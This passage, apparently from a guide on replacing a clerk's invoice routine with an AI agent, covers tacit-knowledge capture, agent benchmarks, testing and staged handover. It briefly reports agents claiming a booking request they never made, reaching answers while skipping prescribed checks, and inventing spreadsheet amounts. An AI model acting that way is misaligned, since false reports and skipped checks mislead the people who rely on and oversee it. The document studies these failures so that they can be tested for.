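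A language model can do some of the interviewing. The agent in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) starts with little information, questions employees, writes up what it has learned, and scores its own write-up to decide how to improve it. This could be an easy way to follow up on known gaps. The score is less useful for finding unknown gaps, because a write-up can look complete even when it leaves out something nobody mentioned, such as the warehouse's part in a routine.

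### When to bring people together

A company also has to decide how early in a project to arrange these conversations. In *Overcoming stickiness*, Szulanski, Ringov and Jensen (2016) examined 2,711 uses of transfer methods in 116 transfers of 37 practices at eight companies. Working side by side or talking face to face gives people much more opportunity to exchange tacit knowledge than sending a document does. A company "front-loads" a transfer if it uses these richer methods mainly while it is still considering the transfer, and "back-loads" it if it saves them for when the recipient is putting the practice in place.

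Front-loading made transfers easier when causal ambiguity was high, and harder when the source and the recipient had an arduous relationship. The first result makes sense because documents are a poor basis for planning if nobody knows which features of the routine matter. The second may arise because people who communicate badly leave early meetings with misunderstandings that end up in the plan, or with more reasons to dislike one another. These numbers are very close to those of Szulanski's 1996 survey, so this study is probably a further analysis of the same transfers and not independent support for his conclusions.

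If the accounts office can't explain why the routine works, the study suggests that the developer should sit with the clerk before designing anything. If the clerk and the developer already distrust each other, they might do better to start with the records and meet once they have specific invoices to discuss.

A routine can easily have both problems at once, and then the two results point in opposite directions. The Denver project dealt with this by working on the relationship first. A manager had the idea of giving the technicians radios, but they had good reason to be wary of gifts from the company. So Orr, who wasn't a manager, spent his three weeks with them partly to find out whether they wanted radios at all. The technicians then helped shape the system.

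### Correcting an agent's drafts

After observation and interviews, the agent can draft decisions for the clerk to correct. People often recognize a mistake in a draft that they would not have thought to warn anyone about. If the agent writes "Approve, because the buyer said yes", the clerk may reply, "She didn't say what it was for." The clerk also sees situations that the agent's own decisions create, as in the DAgger method, where an expert labels the cases the learner gets into.

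A company then needs somewhere to keep the corrections. COLLEAGUE.SKILL writes them straight into the skill file, but the company loses them if it later generates a new file from an updated SOP. Researchers at IBM Japan tried to solve this problem in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*.

Their example is an SOP for approving expenses, in which the employee confirms that a purchase is under $250 and then asks the purchasing manager for approval. The SOP excludes purchases over $250, but it doesn't cover a purchase of exactly $250 or explain how to find the manager's address. A person would ask a colleague or make a sensible guess. A developer building an agent has to settle both points, for instance by telling the agent to look up the address in the staff directory.

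Then the company raises the limit to $300. If the developer made the corrections only in the skill file, a new file generated from the new SOP lacks them, and the developer has to make them again. IBM's system stores them separately:

| Correction | Where the system puts it |
|---|---|
| Which side of the limit an exact match falls on | The SOP |
| Whom to ask if the manager is away | The SOP |
| Which tool finds the manager's address | A separate file of "contextual knowledge" |

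The system proposes changes to the SOP, and a person approves them. When the limit changes, a model generates the new skill file from the SOP and the separate file. Putting exceptions in the SOP is a good choice because staff can read them there and object. Xerox, by contrast, had no formal process for getting Eureka's tips back into the service manuals.

To test the system, the researchers had a model write a skill file from each SOP, which a developer then corrected. The system identified what the developer had added and divided these additions between the SOP and the separate file. A model then wrote a new skill file from those two documents without further help, and in a separate run, a model judged whether it was functionally equivalent to the developer's version. The researchers did this three times for each of eight workflows.

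The main result compares two ways of judging skill files, not skill files made with and without the stored knowledge. Under ordinary instructions, the first judge found equivalence in 3 of the 24 trials (12 percent). The second judge could also consult the stored knowledge and a report on which features stayed the same from run to run, and found equivalence in 14 (58 percent). It didn't count a difference as an error if the stored knowledge accounted for it. Without the report, the rate fell to 29 percent (7 trials), which is probably the better estimate of what the stored knowledge contributed.

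The researchers also revised the SOPs in three ways, and the knowledge already stored from earlier corrections covered 79.5 percent of the new gaps. A person would still have had to fill the rest, about one gap in five, and those may well be the hard ones.

The paper acknowledges that 24 trials are too few to claim statistical significance. It says the eight workflows are based on sample SOPs from the job site Indeed, but gives details of only three, from an earlier, smaller test: expense approval, hiring and copy editing. In that test, 8 of 9 new skill files were equivalent. The SOPs also grew. The expense SOP went from 21 lines to 72, though it would have had about 446 with all the technical details.

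More importantly, no office was using these procedures. The developer invented reasonable rules to fill the gaps, so the experiment shows something about keeping knowledge once somebody has supplied it, but it can't show whether the same process would get a clerk to mention the warehouse.

### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

All these methods end with somebody writing something down, and researchers have long disagreed about what that achieves. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), described four ways companies convert knowledge. In socialization, an apprentice picks up a skill by working next to someone. In externalization, people put tacit knowledge into words. In combination, they join pieces of written knowledge together. In internalization, they practise what they have read until it becomes a skill. Designers of AI systems have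 adopted this model. *Expert Mind* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses interviews and think-aloud sessions to preserve expertise in the energy sector, and presents the system's task as externalization.

Nonaka and Takeuchi's best-known example is a home bread machine whose early versions made bad bread. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel's head baker and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they added ribs inside the machine to imitate it.

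The organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas argued in *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?* (2003) that this misreads Polanyi. When people hammer a nail, they feel the handle in their palm but attend to the nail. For Polanyi, the tacit part of knowing is whatever people rely on in this way while they attend to something else. It is present in all knowledge, including the ability to follow written instructions, so nobody can convert all of it into instructions. A baker who reads "twisting stretch" still has to know how hard to pull. Tsoukas thinks people can still talk about their skills and draw one another's attention to things they had missed, but what they write down is a new description, not the skill in another form.

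Collins takes a position between these two. He thinks people can put relational knowledge into words, but he sees no foreseeable way for them to do the same with collective knowledge.

Tsoukas seems right about what a description contains, but a company can often manage without the knowledge it leaves out. The rule that an approval needs a reason doesn't include the clerk's ability to recognize an evasive answer. It would still have stopped the $900 payment, as long as the agent could tell whether the buyer had given a reason. So the useful test is whether the agent makes good enough decisions with the description and the abilities it already has.

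A recent experiment suggests that experts may not be the best people to write the description. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used 700 real maths tutoring conversations with young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. For each mistake, the data included a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o read examples of both and wrote the steps the experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues compared these steps with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

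They then asked people with no experience of tutoring maths to reply to five mistakes. The final sample was 456 people in five groups, some of which received guidance. People who received steps inferred from the conversations came closer to the experts' scores than people who received the experts' own method. The inferred steps also helped GPT-4o itself write better replies.

This is good evidence that a skill can be described even if the people who have it describe it badly. But GPT-4o also scored the replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and experienced tutors rated only a sample as a check. These scores don't measure whether a pupil learned anything. Cho and colleagues found that the inferred steps mainly captured how experts communicate, which such scores reward. The experts' own method came from one earlier project, so a different kind of interview might have produced a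 better method.

The accounts office couldn't use this approach on its log because the log doesn't include the calls. If the office began recording them, with consent, a model could draft the rules and the clerk could correct the draft.

A model can also acquire knowledge that nobody has described. In *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Sarah O'Connor reports that the investment firm Bridgewater tried using language models to pick out news and documents relevant to its decisions. The models were right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. The firm then trained a smaller model with its own experts and data, which was right about 85 percent of the time. The article doesn't explain how Bridgewater measured accuracy, but the result fits Tsoukas's argument, since the experts could show their judgement case by case even though they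 couldn't put it into a prompt.

### When people would rather not tell

Every method here depends on the cooperation of people who may lose by giving it. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reports that workers are withholding expertise even from colleagues because they fear companies will use it to train AI. The report shows that concealment has become a public concern, but provides little evidence of how common it is.

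In China, some workers have gone further. ForkLog links the popularity of COLLEAGUE.SKILL to reports that employers had dismissed staff after making them document how they worked and made decisions. Users called this practice "worker distillation". In early April 2026, a blogger announced an "anti-distillation" tool that rewrites documents to make them less useful to an agent. She said nobody wanted to become a skill file and then lose their job. ForkLog gives no evidence of how many people have used the tool or how well it works.

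Such a document could be hard to spot. Suppose a clerk writes, "If the buyer can't say what the extra charge is for, ring the warehouse." A rewritten version might be, "Resolve discrepancies with the relevant stakeholders before approval." This is true, sounds professional and would satisfy an auditor, but an agent couldn't act on it, and the clerk could have written it without a tool.

Interviews about real cases make vague answers easier to notice. A clerk can easily give an empty general rule, but it is harder to invent a timeline that agrees with both the log and the buyer's memory. The interviewer still can't learn about a case the clerk chooses not to mention.

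The source's motivation mattered little in Szulanski's 1996 survey, but most of his sources kept their own work and so had little to lose by sharing what they knew. Units too unwilling to begin a transfer would also rarely have appeared in his data. His recipients were people who could ask questions when something was missing, whereas an agent may act on an empty instruction without anyone noticing.

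Xerox's technicians had more at stake than those units but less than the clerk. According to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*, French technicians said in 1992 that they wouldn't share tips, because Xerox judged their districts against one another. Yet they told one another stories all the time, and they contributed to Eureka once it credited them by name. Brand mentions a veteran who suggested a better way to install a machine, saw the company publish it under somebody else's name, and never submitted another idea.

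Technicians had reason to fear what Xerox would do with the time the radios saved. The planners of the Denver project agreed that this time should belong to the technicians, but worried that Xerox would simply give them more work. The district kept managers off the radios, but headquarters later concluded that it could employ fewer technicians if radios made them more efficient.

A clerk who knows of such cases will want to know what will happen to the job before answering questions, so the office should settle this before collecting anything. If the job will continue, the office can say so in writing, credit the clerk for the rules the agent uses, and set aside time for the interviews, whereas Xerox expected technicians to write and check tips on top of their normal work. O'Connor thinks that many workers with hard-to-describe knowledge will have more bargaining power than they expect, and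 that companies where people distrust management will struggle.

Even if the office plans to abolish the clerk's job, it can offer to pay for the clerk's knowledge. An agent that pays every mismatch costs the office $3,000 a month in wrong payments. Paying the former clerk $1,000 a month to answer questions and correct drafts would be worthwhile if it prevented even half of that. It would be better for the office to ask before it builds the agent, because the clerk may refuse.

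## Testing whether the agent can handle exceptions

Once the office has collected the clerk's knowledge, it has to test whether the agent can use it. Counting how often the agent agrees with the clerk on last year's invoices is a poor test, because the costly policy of paying every invoice would score 98 percent. An agent that phones the buyer about all 60 mismatches would score only 94 percent, because the log contains no calls and the agent would take the recorded next step on just 940 of 1,000 invoices.

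Scoring the agent by its agreement with the clerk also treats the clerk's mistakes as correct answers. If the clerk once accidentally approved an invoice twice, an agent that refuses to do the same loses a mark.

### Scoring each kind of exception separately

A better test starts with a list of exception types. The office already has most of the material for it: the variants that its software filtered out, the hard cases from the interviews, and the refunds and complaints that followed past payments. The office should also vary a few conditions that have never changed, for example by testing what the agent does when a buyer doesn't answer the phone.

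For each type of exception, somebody writes several test cases. Each case contains the information the agent would have at that moment, the facts it could get by asking, and the right action. A colleague or a language model can play the buyer, using a card that lists the facts the real buyer would know, and should share those facts only if the agent asks.

Sometimes the agent should stop. If the buyer can't say what an extra charge is for and the warehouse is closed, the agent should hold the invoice and tell the clerk. The test also needs ordinary invoices, since otherwise an agent that stopped at every invoice would get a perfect score.

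Suppose the agent gets the results below. The office guesses that a fraudster sends one invoice a year with a changed bank account, and that paying it would cost $20,000.

| Type of invoice | Right action | Errors in the test | Cases a month | Cost of one error | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary match | Pay without asking | 2 of 100 | 940 | $5 | $94 |
| Mismatch, buyer agreed | Ask, then pay | 6 of 60 | 40 | $20 | $80 |
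| Mismatch, buyer did not agree | Ask, then hold | 3 of 60 | 20 | $150 | $150 |
| Already approved once | Stop and tell the clerk | 2 of 20 | 0.25 | $2,000 | $50 |
| Match, but a new bank account | Stop and confirm by phone | 4 of 20 | 0.08 | $20,000 | $333 |

In a normal month this agent would handle about 97.6 percent of invoices correctly, slightly less than the 98 percent for an agent that pays every invoice. But its errors would cost about $700 and its calls another $300, while the agent that pays everything would lose $3,000 on mismatches alone. Nearly half of the $700 comes from a fraud that somebody attempts once a year, so the developer should work on that first. The estimate is rough because 4 errors in 20 cases are compatible with a true error rate of about 6 to 44 percent.

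The grader should check what the agent did as well as what it reported. Microsoft describes a travel agent that tells a customer it has requested a quiet room when the request field in the booking is still empty. For its own test set of 507 business tasks, Microsoft inspects the records the agent leaves behind. It also ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. The office should repeat its cases too, because an agent that holds an invoice on one run may pay it on the next.

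An agent can also reach the right answer while skipping steps. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested agents on SOP-Bench, Amazon's collection of business procedures. In the procedure for vetting business customers, 31 to 49 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs in which the agent carried out none of the prescribed checks. An invoice agent could likewise hold the right invoices by guessing from the supplier's name, but its guesses would fail as soon as an honest supplier made a mistake. So the grader should check for the phone call as well as the right decision.

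### How many cases are enough

Say the agent wrongly pays a fraction *p* of the invoices it should hold. The chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the agent wrongly pays fewer than 5 percent of such invoices, the office needs to test it on about 60 of them without a single error. The clerk holds 20 invoices in every 1,000, so a random sample would need about 3,000 invoices, or three months of work, to include 60 of them.

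Sixty cases are enough only if the agent makes no mistakes. With one mistake, the office needs 93 cases to support the same claim, and with two it needs 124, which take more than six months to collect. The office also has to choose the number beforehand, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough. The bound also fails if the developer corrects the agent after a mistake and reruns the same 60 invoices, because the correction was designed to fix one of them. Even if the agent makes no mistakes in the test, it could still make one wrong payment a month, since 5 percent of 20 monthly cases is 1.

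Running one invoice 60 times doesn't help either. It shows whether the agent is consistent on that invoice, but not how it handles others.

The office could avoid the wait by using last year's log, which contains about 240 held invoices. This works only if the agent hasn't learned from those invoices and somebody can find out what the buyer said about each one. In the imagined audit, the grounds for 8 of 10 held invoices weren't recorded anywhere, and buyers won't remember most of them a year later.

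For rarer exceptions, waiting is hopeless. Double approvals happen three times a year, so 60 of them would take 20 years.

### Cases that somebody makes up

The office has to make up most of its rare test cases, and a person who knows the work could write 60 in a few days. The 3/*n* bound then applies only to the kind of case that person writes. If the agent handles 60 made-up bank fraud attempts without an error, it can probably handle frauds like the ones the writer imagined.

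Made-up cases are often too easy because the writer knows the answer and makes the clue obvious, for example by labeling an overcharge "unauthorized surcharge", which rarely happens in real records. Made-up cases also leave out situations nobody thought of. Generating them from the agent's own instructions is a particular mistake, because simulated customers made that way can't expose a rule missing from those instructions.

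The answer key can be wrong as well. A cleaned-up version of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, keeps only 26 of the original 50, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Some of the other 24 had answers that broke the airline's policy, such as cancelling a flight that agents were not allowed to cancel. Schabert and Peters found a similar fault in SOP-Bench. In a warehouse procedure, the barcode-checking tool's result depended on whether the order number was odd or even. An agent that followed the procedure got the wrong answer in 41 percent of cases, and agents that skipped the tool scored higher.

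The test writer can start from a real invoice and make a pair of cases that differ in one fact, such as whether the buyer remembers agreeing to a rush charge. The right action differs between the two, so an agent that always pays or always holds fails every pair. The clerk can then take the test without seeing the answers. If the clerk disagrees with the answer key, the key may well be wrong.

The office can use real invoices to test mismatches, which are common enough to collect, and constructed cases to test rarer exceptions. It should report the two sets of results separately, because a combined error rate would describe a mix of invoices that no office receives.

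### Rules hidden in the software

Some exceptions come from software that changes records in the background. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company on a practice copy of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests and equipment. It has more than 4,000 business rules, which change a record as soon as something triggers them, and 55 active workflows, which carry out longer chains of steps. The agents can't see most of this.

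One workflow lowers a user's security clearance if the user has more than three pieces of equipment. Another then takes away any equipment that needs a higher clearance than the user now has. An agent that assigns a user a fourth laptop gets a message that the assignment succeeded, with no mention of the clearance. In an accounts office, approving an invoice for half an order might automatically close the purchase order, leaving the invoice for the other half with no open order to match. An experienced clerk would know to mark the first invoice as partial.

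The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, agents have to get something done while obeying stated rules, which takes 13 steps on average. In another 50, they have to find which action in a sequence broke a rule. In the other 134, they have to predict what an action will change in the database, or work out the action from the changes.

Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 practical tasks twice, once with the software's normal responses and once with an audit log that also showed every change to the database. An agent could also complete a task by recognizing that it was impossible.

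| Model | Completed, normal responses | Completed without breaking a rule | Completed, with audit log | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With normal responses, Gemini 3 Pro completed 19 tasks but broke a rule in 16 of them, which a test of completion alone would have missed. The audit log raised the number of tasks completed without breaking a rule from 1 to 7 for GPT-5.1 and from 2 to 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missing information therefore explains a good part of the failures, but even the best model failed 70 percent of the time when it could see every change. The models also predicted changes with less than 30 percent accuracy.

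These rates don't estimate how often agents would fail in ordinary work, because experts wrote some of the tasks as traps in which actions that look fine set off a hidden violation. Companies may also be unable to give agents an audit log, which is expensive to keep and often requires special access.

A method published in October gets much further by having the agent learn the hidden rules. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, put a control program between the model and its tools. It works like this:

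1. Before each action, code checks the agent's proposal against company policy. It allows the action, requests more information or blocks it.
2. After each action, a model updates a ledger of what it knows about the records involved.
3. After practice tasks, a model looks for changes that the known rules can't explain and suggests a hidden rule that might have caused them.
4. Another model tries out the suspected rule in a fresh copy of the system. It adds the rule to the ledger only if the results support it.

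In one case, the system's first hypothesis was that the software raised the cost of any item above $10,000. Trials with cheaper items showed that the software actually changed the cost whenever somebody created an item. Across four models, the ledgers ended up with 54 facts, 49 fully correct and 5 partly correct.

The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Plain agent | With policy checks and state tracking | After learning from practice |
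|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

For most models, checks and state tracking helped little until the agent had learned the hidden rules. When Gao and colleagues removed the learned rules from the finished GLM system, its score fell from 75 to 40 percent.

There were only 20 test tasks, however, so each one is worth five percentage points. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 56 to 94 percent, and the method beat the best rival by only one to three tasks. The test tasks were also new variants of the same ten types that the system had practised on. An accounts office could use this approach in a copy of its payment software and might discover that approving a partial invoice closes the order, but it couldn't discover what a buyer remembers.

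### Following written procedures

SOP-Bench and SOP-Maze give the agent the whole procedure, so no rules are hidden from it. Failures on these benchmarks show what can go wrong even after a company has written its exceptions down.

On the original *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), two types of agent completed an average of 27 and 48 percent of tasks. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* still quoted these figures in November 2026 as the level of the best agents, but they are long out of date. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on a larger, 2,411-task version, and the best model averaged 72.4 percent. The best result for each procedure ranged from just under 60 percent for vetting business customers to 100 percent for registering patients.

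Experts wrote the procedures, which have some of the vagueness of real ones. Nandi and colleagues show a real clinic's instructions that tell staff twice to verify a patient's insurance, without explaining how to do it or why to repeat it. Clinic staff would probably know. Irrelevant tools also lowered performance. On a video-labelling procedure, one model succeeded 37 percent of the time with only the six tools it needed and 20.8 percent of the time with 20 others added.

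Schabert and Peters report the newest SOP-Bench scores, for four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They first rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for decisions and the treatment of unusual cases. With the full rewritten procedure in their instructions, the models got 61 to 85.5 percent of tasks right, counting only runs in which the agent used at least half of the expected tools. In a separate comparison, the rewriting raised one model's score from 61 to 78 percent. An office may therefore gain as much from spelling out the exceptions as from buying a better model.

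They then had a server give the agent the procedure one step at a time. The agent almost stopped reaching correct answers without doing the prescribed checks, and the smallest model's score rose from 61 to 67.5 percent. The larger models showed no clear gain in accuracy, and results got much worse on some procedures with many branches because the agent couldn't look ahead. For example, an invoice agent would make many needless calls if it received "phone the buyer" before it could read "unless the supplier has a rush contract."

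SOPBench, a different benchmark with nearly the same name, comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol scored highest, at 73.1 percent. Of the classified failures, 79 percent were errors in following the procedure and about 8 percent were errors in using tools. Instructions refined using the results of earlier attempts raised a Qwen model's score from about 53 to 66 percent. Extra steps for recovering from errors didn't reliably help once the agent had those instructions.

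*SOP-Maze* is the more useful of these benchmarks for exceptions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) drew its 397 tasks from requests that departments of the Chinese company Meituan had sent to language models. They chose inputs that had given users trouble. The best of 18 models scored 46 out of 100 but answered only 132 tasks (33 percent) correctly, because the scoring gave a fifth of a mark for a wrong answer in the right format.

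The models made three kinds of error:

- They took a wrong branch or skipped a step, often because they assumed that they had already met its conditions. They also tended to apply a general rule when the procedure told them to give priority to a more specific one.
- They misread ordinary conversation. One customer threatened to complain and later said "I'll let it slide this time", but models still recorded a complaint.
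- They made mistakes with times and sums.

An agent that mishandles an exception would usually do so by applying the general rule, even when its instructions include the exception. An office can test for this by including invoices to which two rules apply, such as one with a small mismatch from a supplier whose charges the clerk always checks. All the scores are from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) split the tasks into 3,422 subtasks in a later version of the benchmark, and report that nearly all leading models still struggle.

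### An experiment on unwritten exceptions

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent trained on one firm's records learns that firm's unwritten exceptions. In SOP-Bench and SOP-Maze, the agent is given the procedure. In *World of Workflows*, it has no record of how staff dealt with the hidden rules. The builders in τ^τ-Bench worked from a firm's files, but the firm was simulated and every rule was in the files or the client's answers.

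An experiment could test this directly:

1. Recruit about ten firms that have the same routine, such as paying suppliers. In each, researchers watch and interview the staff and list 20 exceptions that appear in no written procedure. They keep the list secret from the people who build the agents.
2. Sort the exceptions by whether the firm's records contain any trace of the grounds for them.
3. Build four agents for each firm from the same model. One gets only the manual. The others also get a year of the firm's records, a year of another firm's records, or the firm's own records and permission to question its staff.
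4. For each exception, write three pairs of cases in which one changed fact reverses the right action. Have experienced staff check the answers.
5. Count an exception as recovered if the agent gets all three pairs right. An agent that guessed between two actions would do this only once in 64 tries.

The most important comparison is between the agent given the firm's own records and the agent given another firm's. A language model already knows a lot about how companies pay suppliers, so it will get some exceptions right without learning anything about the firm being tested. If having the firm's own records made no difference, the agent with those records would recover more exceptions in at least nine of the ten firms only about 1 percent of the time.

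A firm's own records shouldn't help the agent handle exceptions that left no trace in them. If they seem to help, either the test cases give away the answer or the researchers overlooked something in the records. Testing the agent that can question staff would show how much of the remaining gap its questions close and how much staff time they take.

The secret list would be incomplete, because people forget exceptions and may not want to mention them. The researchers could follow each firm for several more months, have the agents draft decisions that nobody carries out, and count the exceptions that come up that aren't on the list. Firms may also refuse to let outsiders publish how often their staff depart from the manual.

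A single office can run a small version of this test for almost nothing. Before the developer starts, the clerk writes down ten exceptions and gives the list to somebody else, who turns it into test cases once the agent is ready.

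## Handing over the work and keeping the routine repairable

An agent that has passed its tests has not yet paid a real supplier. The office can limit the damage from anything the tests missed by handing over the work in stages and making sure people can take it back.

### A handover in stages

At first the agent drafts a decision on every invoice but doesn't act on it. The clerk reads the draft only after deciding, because a clerk who sees "Pay" first may agree with it. Buyers won't want to answer the same question twice by phone, so the agent can write down what it would ask, and the clerk can pass on only the part of the buyer's answer that its question would have drawn out.

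Next, the agent pays matching invoices on its own while the clerk handles everything else. The money goes out at five o'clock, so the clerk still has time to take an invoice out of the batch.

After that, the agent takes over exceptions one type at a time. The office has to define each type by something visible before anyone decides how to handle the exception. It can hand over "mismatches under $25" but not "mismatches that should be paid", because deciding which mismatches to pay and which to hold is part of the work being handed over.

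| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the clerk | Drafts every decision | It would have wrongly paid none of 600 matching invoices | |
| Ordinary invoices | Pays matches, drafts the rest | It makes no serious error in 60 drafts for one type of exception | It pays a wrong bank account or pays twice |
| One type of exception | Handles that type too | The same, for the next type | The same, or it makes four cheaper wrong payments in a month |

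By the 3/*n* rule, 600 clean drafts mean that the agent probably pays fewer than 0.5 percent of matching invoices wrongly, or under five a month. Collecting those drafts takes about three weeks, while collecting 60 mismatches under $25 takes five months. For larger mismatches, the office should count only invoices that ought to be held, because easier ones would otherwise make up most of the 60. Double approvals are too rare for the agent ever to qualify, so the clerk keeps handling them.

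The limit of four allows for bad luck. An agent that averages one wrong payment a month will make four or more in only about 2 percent of months. These thresholds are rules of thumb based on the invented costs, and an office with more to lose should tighten them. It should also write them down before the handover starts, because after a few months of savings staff will be tempted to explain an error away.

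Drafts can't show how people will react to the agent. A buyer may answer a message from software more carelessly than a call from a colleague, so the first weeks of each stage need closer checking. A new model, new payment software or a revised SOP is also a reason to go back to drafts for a while.

### Cases the agent doesn't recognize

Many companies plan to let the agent do the easy work and pass the hard cases to people. This protects the office only when the agent recognizes that a case is hard.

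Suppose the agent asks the buyer about every mismatch, pays if the buyer confirms the charge, and passes everything else to the clerk. For 15 of the 20 invoices a month that the clerk would hold, the buyer says that nobody agreed to the charge, and the agent passes the invoice on. For the other five, the buyer says the charge is "probably fine". The clerk would have asked what it was for, but the agent takes the answer as a confirmation and pays, which costs the office $750 a month.

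If the agent recognizes a share *r* of the 20, and the clerk correctly handles a share *c* of those, the number of wrong payments is

20(1 − *rc*).

With *r* = 0.75, even a perfect clerk leaves five wrong payments. The clerk also cannot notice them, because the 15 invoices that arrive are all sensible referrals and make the agent appear to be doing well.

The office could have the agent pass on all 60 mismatches, but then the clerk does as much exception handling as before.

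Somebody therefore has to check cases that the agent did not pass on, and they are more likely to find errors if they check the mismatches. The agent paid 985 invoices, including 45 mismatches. A random check of 15 of the 985 has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one of the five wrong payments, compared with 88 percent for a random check of 15 of the 45 mismatches.

### What happens to the people who get only the hard cases

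Going back a stage also requires a clerk who can still do the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automation can undermine that ability. The paper discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where computers ran normal operations and human operators were supposed to take over when something went wrong.

Designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable. But they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. Those tasks need more skill than average because they arise when something unusual is happening, and the operator now gets less practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by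 hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

Watching the computer is a poor substitute for practice. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

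Operators also need to know what has been going on. Some arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A control system can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An agent that fills a spreadsheet with invented amounts makes its failure hard to notice.

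Bainbridge's paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments. Parts of it apply less to an office, where a clerk has no manual skill to lose. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, as holding a doubtful invoice for a day usually is. But the loss of background knowledge applies fully. A clerk who handles 1,000 invoices learns what each supplier normally charges and which buyers are vague on the phone, while one who sees only 15 referrals a month has much less to compare them with.

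### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best measurements of skill loss from recent AI come from doctors who perform colonoscopies. The software marks possible growths in the bowel on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, but they found them in 145. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which describes the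 study's design, found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in medicine.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients may have differed, for instance if doctors began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found an association after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had measured.

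A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so detection rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

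| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning, so they didn't keep what they had gained while using the AI.

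Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it. The loss may therefore reflect a habit that fades once people have to look for themselves. This would fit an earlier experiment, which found that doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on.

The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for this group also includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over nearly two years could have hidden a loss.

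Together, the studies make some loss of skill plausible, but they do not establish how large or lasting it is. The people in them also kept doing the whole examination, with help. The accounts clerk would stop handling most invoices, which is closer to what worried Bainbridge, and these trials did not measure the effect of stopping.

### Routines that change after the agent has learned them

A clerk who forgets nothing may still remember a routine that no longer fits. *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) draws on about 1,750 hours that Feldman spent over four years with the staff who ran student housing at a large American university. Feldman intended to learn what keeps routines stable and picked yearly routines because they seemed least likely to change, but most of them changed substantially.

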